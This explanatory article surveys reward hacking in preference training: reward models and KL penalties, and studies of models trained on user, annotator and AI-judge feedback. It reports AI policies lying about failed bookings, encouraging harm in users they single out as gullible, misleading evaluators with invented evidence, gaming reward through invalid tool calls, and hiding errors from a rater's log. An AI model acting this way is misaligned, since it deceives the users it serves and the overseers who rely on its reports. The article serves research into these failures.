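# Reward hacking and safeguards in preference training: users, paid annotators and AI judges compared

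## What is preference training, and what does it mean to game the feedback?

Preference training is a stage in making a language model in which developers train it to produce outputs that raters judge better. It usually follows two other stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. The qualities left to improve are largely tact, safety, tone and usefulness, where there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch, so developers collect comparisons and train the model on those. When the raters are people, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

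OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company hired 40 contractors using a screening test, had them rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and fine-tuned the model on those rankings. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, which are much narrower than human values.

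A model can win more approval by giving better answers or by giving answers that only look better to whoever is judging. The training procedure has no built-in way to distinguish the two.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies his textbook on RLHF, uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers. One explains that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater picks the first, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers.

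"Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one shown. Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong and the pair is still usable for training. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have often kept only which answer was preferred when training.

Many thousands of such picks go into training a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that produces a score. To get from picks to scores they assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

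$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the picks that raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all pairs. If the reward model already puts the good sky answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has the order backwards by a point, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

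The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes a single underlying scale of quality and treats disagreement between raters as noise around it, although real raters differ in what they value. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

In the last step the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person rates these answers. That is the point of having a reward model, and it is also the danger, since the policy can drift towards outputs unlike anything the raters saw, for which the scores may be badly wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving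 away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. To compute the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, we take the natural logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model, then average over the answers the policy now gives. An answer that has become ten times as probable has a log-ratio of about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 its penalty is 0.23 points of reward. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model and so raises the optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards high-reward outputs.

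The penalty measures only how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the same whether training makes a clear explanation ten times more likely or a flattering one ten times more likely, so it limits real improvement as well as gaming.

Several common methods skip parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs. It therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers collecting such feedback generally have no second answer to the same prompt to compare. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N answers,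 and the reward model picks the one to show. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of reward models alongside their use in training.

Developers now combine these methods. According to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, leading models as of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and preference training is now used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

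### Users, paid annotators and AI judges

Users rate answers to their own questions. They usually see one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though products sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted better than any outside rater does, but they often don't know whether the answer is right, since that may be why they asked. They also don't see everything the model did. Williams and colleagues describe an assistant whose booking tool returns an error, where the user sees only the message that follows, which may claim success. Users rate answers on the spot, while the results of bad advice may take weeks to appear. Nobody has asked them to apply the developer's standards, so a thumbs up can mean "correct", "thank you" or "I like being agreed with". Providers get these ratings for free, which is a large part of their appeal.

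Paid annotators follow instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. They typically compare answers side by side, often to prompts that somebody else wrote, and they don't bear the consequences of the advice. They know the developer's criteria better than a user does, but they know less about the asker's situation. They do the task to earn a living, and how well that encourages careful judgment depends on how the job is designed.

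An AI judge is a language model whose prompt contains the request, one or more answers, and written criteria, which may be a rubric or a longer list of principles called a constitution. It can use only the text in its prompt and what it retained from its own training. It doesn't get tired or have pay at stake, but a blind spot in the judge affects every label it produces. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives a rule of thumb in its preview of the chapter on synthetic data that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Bias is the greater worry for gaming, because random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, while a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error.

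The feedback sources also differ in how much information the policy has about its judge. A conversation contains clues about the user, so training can produce one behaviour for gullible users and another for everyone else. The policy usually has no such clues about annotators. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes annotator feedback harder to game, since only tricks that work on average across the whole pool are rewarded. They note an exception for annotators who chat with the policy themselves and so reveal something about who they are. The argument seems weaker for AI judges, because if one fixed model does all the judging, a trick only has to work on that model.

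Training on AI judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In its older form, the judge labels pairs of answers and the developer trains a reward model on those labels, just as with human labels. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each output while the policy is training, without a reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared the two on summarisation and dialogue. The older form performed about as well as training on human labels, and direct RLAIF did better than the older form. The two forms also differ in what the policy can game. With a reward model, the policy trains against an imperfect copy of the judge's past verdicts. Direct RLAIF removes the copying errors but gives the policy a chance to game the judge directly with every output.

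People outside the companies don't know how much the newest commercial models rely on each source. Lambert says this specifically about the balance between human and AI labels.

### Where approval and quality come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that people tend to conflate under the word "reward". The first is intended quality, or what the developer wants from an output, which might take several experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is the judgment of one rater with a few minutes to spend. The third is the reward used in training, usually a reward model's estimate of the rater's judgment.

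One of their tasks shows how intended quality and the rater's judgment can differ. The policy receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and a question with two possible answers, and it must choose one and argue for it. Suppose it chooses the wrong answer and defends it with a fluent argument built on selective quotation. The intended quality is zero. The rater has only three minutes, too little time to read the passage properly. The argument is coherent and quotes the passage, so she approves it. Her honest judgment differs from the intended quality because her time and attention are limited.

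Suppose a developer trains a reward model on thousands of approvals like hers. Raters tended to approve confident arguments with quotations, so the reward model learns to score quotations highly. It might then give top marks to an answer that strings together eight quotations with hardly any argument, which the same rater would immediately reject. This is the gap between judgment and training reward. The policy trains on the final score, so it can gain reward through either gap.

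Wen and colleagues also measured these gaps in a programming task. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers imitated this by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, just below the 0.63 correlation between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those verdicts. The training reward therefore matched the raters' verdicts fairly well, but those verdicts were a mediocre guide to correctness. Matching them more closely would not have fixed that larger problem. Direct RLAIF has the same limitation, because using the judge's score as the reward closes the gap between judgment and training reward but does not correct the judge's errors.

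### Gaming, shirking and misreading

Reward hacking means raising the training reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. Feedback gaming is reward hacking that exploits the weaknesses of whoever gives the feedback, and a gameable rater is a human or AI who can be led to approve a bad output. The best-known form of feedback gaming is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, three days after releasing it.

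A policy can game the feedback without planning to. Its answers vary at random, some please the rater more, and training makes those more frequent. This can happen even when the rater is honest. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs up because she enjoyed it has reported her reaction truthfully, but her reaction isn't what the developer wanted to know.

Shirking and misreporting are failures of the rater. An annotator may shirk by clicking through pairs without reading them, or a user may misreport by rewarding harmful answers to push the model toward giving them. Williams and colleagues list this kind of misreporting as one source of bad feedback. These labels would be bad whatever the policy had learned.

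A reward model can also learn the wrong preferences from honest labels. The resulting bad outputs are often obvious, as they are with automatic scoring rules. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that was trained on a standard word-overlap score and produced barely readable summaries. They consider exploiting such a proxy easier and less harmful than misleading people. It is easier because training optimises the policy directly for the proxy and never for the human verdict, and less harmful because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. The cause is sometimes harder to identify. When a model's answers grow longer and worse, the reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference for detail, or the raters may have been approving padding.

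Showing the suspect answer to people again helps to identify what went wrong. If the original rater rejects an answer that the reward model scored highly, the model predicted her judgment incorrectly. If she approved it, but another rater who works carefully under the same time limit rejects it, she probably judged it carelessly. If careful raters approve it too, and only an expert with unlimited time finds the flaw, the raters could not have caught it with the time and expertise they had.

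Even that last result shows only that the raters can be gamed. Showing that training taught the policy to exploit them requires comparing the model before and after training. Wen and colleagues compare the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that a rater accepts as good, using only questions that both versions of the model get wrong. Raters who were careless all along would give a high rate for both versions, so a rise after training, with the same pool of raters and the same time limit, suggests that the change came from the policy. Careless rating and gaming can reinforce each other, though, because an annotator who skims will reward whatever looks good to someone skimming, and a policy trained on her labels will produce more of it.

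## What happens when models are trained on users' ratings?

Training on user ratings can teach a model to win approval it hasn't earned. Williams and colleagues showed this most clearly, in simulation. They used simulated thumbs up and thumbs down to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and compared its behaviour before and after. Evidence from live products is less clear, because companies change several things at once and publish only some of what they find, but it includes milder failures of the same kind.

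### Four simulated products

The researchers built four settings and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write roughly 128,000 opening situations for them. In each round of training, the policy replied to users in a sample of these situations, and a second AI model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The reward was an average weighted by the rater model's probabilities, so if the rater put 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 6, the reply earned 7.4. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the policy on both with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated policy.

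In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling, drug use or violence and want encouragement to give in, which the policy learned to provide. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy called this a temporary loan and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, the tool call always fails, but the user can't see the failure. Users gave low ratings to replies that admitted the error, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to keep asking for details as if the call had not failed. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather.

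Users in the action-advice setting are undecided about something risky, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge people towards the risky choice. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their views. The policy's answers already tended to agree with those views before this training, and by the end they agreed strongly with the most extreme positions.

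The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because their version of KTO relies on chance variation to find better-rated replies, and the original policy rarely wrote anything harmful outside the action-advice setting. Small differences between ordinary replies were apparently enough to start the change towards harmful ones. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became harmful. Some of the behaviour carried over to new situations. For example, a policy trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

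### Targeting a small minority

Those results assume that every user is gameable. That is reasonable for failed bookings, since no user can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice above encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Each user came with notes from earlier sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

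A little arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that encouragement gains $g$ points of reward with a gameable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, and that the available clues imply a probability $p$ that this user is gameable. Encouragement then raises the expected reward whenever

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

If the gain from gaming a gameable user equals the loss from trying it on anyone else, the policy benefits on average only when the probability $p$ that a user is gameable exceeds 50%. Clear notes push $p$ close to 1 for a few users and close to 0 for the rest, so the policy can get the gain without the loss. Vague clues protect a rare group much better. If 2% of users are gameable and the gain and loss are equal, the policy benefits from acting on a clue only when that clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others.

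A policy can learn to target gameable users from a clue that doesn't describe their weakness. In one follow-up experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to target the red group faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the policy more careful at first. In another follow-up, the opening messages were identical, so the policy could tell users apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

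Half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, so the results don't show that a policy can identify a 2% minority from weak clues. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may have stronger clues, though.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed existing safety datasets into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. A likely reason is that the safety examples cover different requests, while the user ratings still reward the harmful replies in the situations where they occur.

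They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a constitution, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the benefits of the better versions didn't add up when they were combined.

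The results were most disappointing in the booking setting, even though the filter had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter stopped the policy from learning to claim false success. But with those lies removed, steering the user away from booking was among the best-rated behaviours left, and the policy learned that instead. Users would eventually have discovered a missing booking, but they might never notice that a chatbot had talked them out of a trip.

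In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the conversations it was meant to remove, and those that passed were much less harmful than average. Training on them still made the policy harmful. The filter had let through borderline cases, and training apparently pushed the policy further in the same direction.

Standard tests often missed this behavior. The researchers ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on the trained policies, and even those trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gameable, any difference in scores disappeared. Mixing in safety data improved the therapy policy's scores without making it much safer with the users it had learned to exploit, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked. An AI judge that read replies to prompts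 like those used in training did better than the benchmarks, but it caught open encouragement of harm more reliably than subtle steering. Auditors as well as developers can therefore miss harm that only a minority of users see.

When the researchers asked a therapy policy to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Their instructions pushed it hard to explain its motives, and they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Still, a developer couldn't rely on the written reasoning to reveal the harmful behavior.

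### From simulated users to real ones

The study's main limitation is that AI models supplied all the ratings, as well as creating and playing the users. The researchers also gave the raters for gameable users different instructions from the other raters. The study therefore shows how training responds to gameable ratings but doesn't measure how many real people give such ratings. It also provides evidence about AI raters, since the policy learned to satisfy Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, in the action-advice setting, GPT-4o-mini. However, an AI judge applying a developer's quality standards may be harder to satisfy than one playing a person who wants encouragement.

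Some evidence suggests that real users reward the wrong things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared users' ratings of real conversations with an AI assistant, including some with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the assistant will distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For every type of risk examined, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall baseline. This is a correlation among the conversations that users chose to rate, and people who confide in a chatbot may be more generous raters. But a model trained on those ratings would receive the same reward whatever the explanation.

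Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They say training for engagement could have caused this behaviour. Nobody has shown that it did, and companion apps attract lonely users however their makers train the models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

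OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented product failure. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains on several reward signals together, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

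Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 1 to 0.6. If its weight rises to 0.6 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.2 to 1.

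The shift towards sycophancy can't be blamed on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March, before the April update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

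OpenAI's offline tests before release raised no concerns, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, describes a sharper disagreement. In that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

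Those A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such tests, so this final check had much the same weakness as the new training signal. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source, and the company gave it less weight.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Altman acknowledged the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

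In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when advice pleases users at first but later turns out badly, but less when a user is happy to be flattered for years. In its fuller account, OpenAI made promises that depend less on user approval. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

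### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Meta has published more detailed results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

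At first, the reward model accurately predicted how often users would give hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate. The team then used it as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on data from expert annotators. They trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to hearts and tested them on real users.

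| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from roughly 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many. The policy that achieved the 28% gain lost four times as much helpfulness as the moderate one, although Han and colleagues summarise their result as a gain of up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

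Users gave more hearts, mainly for role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the replies became more cheerful. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often tap one as they leave a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but a policy can say goodbye at any time. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The most heavily trained policy sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of a reply.

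The misplaced goodbyes seem more like the result of a reward model mispredicting honest ratings than of users being tricked. The published results don't settle this, because they give the heart rate for each policy as a whole and not for the misplaced goodbyes. Han and colleagues kept the weight on hearts low in this study, but they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

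The heart model also gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because users seldom reward them. Users also occasionally rate strategically. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team left most of them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract both problems.

Another Meta team went further and decided against using such predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They also built models to predict user signals such as hearts, thumbs, and whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found several biases in these models:

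- Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when a concrete answer arrives. The prediction model therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings by recognising the type of request without judging the quality of the reply.
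- A user who is already happy may give a thumbs up to a mediocre reply. The model then gives that reply credit for what came before it.

Users give a thumbs up to one message, but they may be reacting to the whole conversation or to its ending, and the reward model has to infer which.

The team's twelfth version, V12, was an example of over-optimisation. The team tracked how often their reward models scored a new version's replies higher than the previous version's. On user conversations, successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7% on user conversations but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. When real users tried it, the engagement of active users fell by 2.9% and the measure of how many people engaged hardly changed. Emoji use had also jumped around this time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce replies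 that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

V12 can be weaker evidence about thumbs ratings than it first appears. The published account attributes its failure to overfitting to the reward models in general and doesn't isolate the models of user signals. The 65% limit is also based mainly on one clear failure among eight deployed versions. The team could recognise that failure only because users became less engaged. If a version had used flattery to keep people talking, it would have counted as a success under both the reward model and the A/B test, because engagement was the goal.

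Nie and colleagues still use two of the signals, the predicted thumbs up and the predicted continuation, to choose training examples. As in best-of-N selection, the reward models pick the best of several replies, but here that reply is added to the training set if its score is high enough. The two user signals are used in this ranking alongside the annotator-based score. The team says this has kept win rates below 70%.

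Selecting good replies this way is not enough to make training safe. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, for roughly 10,000 steps, and still got the goodbyes. One difference is that their heart model had its own set of prompts, where its score alone determined the best reply. In the CharacterFlywheel system, a reply that scores well on the thumbs model must also do well on annotators' preferences.

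### Judging by what users do

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, with rewards based on how programmers react to the model's responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of one version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

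Composer also learned to exploit this system. The team originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after noticing that the share of replies containing edits had begun to fall sharply.

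Both tricks exploited the way Cursor converted behaviour into reward, and neither depended on persuading a programmer that bad code was good. Cursor's reward encouraged clarifying questions because asking one carried no risk, whereas the hearts and thumbs used at Meta discouraged them because people reward final answers. Whether training on user feedback makes a model ask too many or too few questions can depend on how the developer scores a turn in which nothing gets done.

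Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. That is plausible for code that fails immediately, but an edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in a project for months, and Cursor's measure would count it as a success until somebody found the flaw.

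## Do models also learn to game paid annotators?

Paid annotators have weaknesses too, but Williams and colleagues expect them to be harder to game than users, because the policy usually doesn't know who will rate its answer. Targeting the 2% of users who were gullible was worthwhile for the policy, but without clues about who is rating, it would have to flatter every annotator to win over a similar 2%, and would probably lose far more reward than it gained.

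That protection doesn't extend to weaknesses that most of the pool shares. Annotators generally have limited time, they can't judge what they can't see, and many of them may like the same things in an answer. If training on their labels teaches a model to game them, it will probably exploit these weaknesses.

### Wrong answers that paid raters approve

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test on real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Then they paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. To judge the programs, they recruited 10 students who knew Python, had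 ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

Annotators earned more for correct judgments. They received $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly. For programs, a judgment made with full confidence earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

The training rewards came from sources other than these evaluators. In one version of the question task, the reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In the other, it learned from judgments people made without a time limit in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments on AI debate. The programming reward was the two-test check described earlier.

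| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier debate judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The second row is the most striking because, after the model was trained, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers to each question. Their overall approval rose by only 6 points while their approval of wrong answers rose by 24, so they probably also rejected more of the right ones than before.

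Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors on the trained model's output, depending on the setting.

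The evaluators' comments suggest what fooled them. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Its code was also more tangled, which made faults harder to find by reading. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

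Even taken at face value, this doesn't quite test whether models game paid annotators. Chatbot Arena voters are unpaid and rate answers to their own prompts, so they are closer to users. In all three settings, the policy learned from one source of approval and then misled a different group of people. That is worrying because a model can evidently mislead people without training on their labels. But it doesn't show what happens when the same annotators keep labelling as the policy changes.

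### The missing story

The question-answering results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had no obvious wish to discredit the study, since they originally wanted to extend it to AI feedback, and Carroll had co-led the simulated-user experiments, which cited Wen and colleagues' findings as support. They became suspicious when the policies they trained with the published code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

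The code cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound right.

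They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

To see how much the story mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed it again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so this run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. Their summary claims that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking, yet removing the story again did not bring the hacking back. The older model or its prompting must have played some part. Their definition is also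 narrow, and this run may still qualify if reward hacking only requires the reward to rise without any real gain in quality.

The critique has other limits. The team redid only one of the three settings because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also didn't repeat the human study. A policy that answers 72% of questions correctly could still defend its remaining wrong answers more persuasively than before, and only human evaluators could show whether it does. For programming, the team found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that evaluators struggled with, but nobody has tested this.

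Wen and colleagues defend their design, saying that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, where people don't have time to check a long text, and that judges in the earlier debate experiments didn't see the whole story either. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may still do it. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other help in telling whether an argument was right, and that the original paper mentions neither feature of the setup.

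The defence is partly convincing, since developers do ask raters to judge more than they can read. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model never saw it and so had less information than the people it stood in for. It is even stranger that the policy couldn't see the passage either, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it is asked about.

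The measurements on people still hold. Evaluators with money at stake approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the model usually couldn't produce a correct answer, and it was trained on a reward that couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The evaluators' mistakes are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training on annotators' labels has the same effect.

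### Errors that the rater cannot see

A developer can fix the missing story by passing it to the reward model. Other gaps between the information available to the policy and to its rater are harder to close, especially when the policy uses software as well as writing text. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this problem partial observability and analyse it mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

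In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

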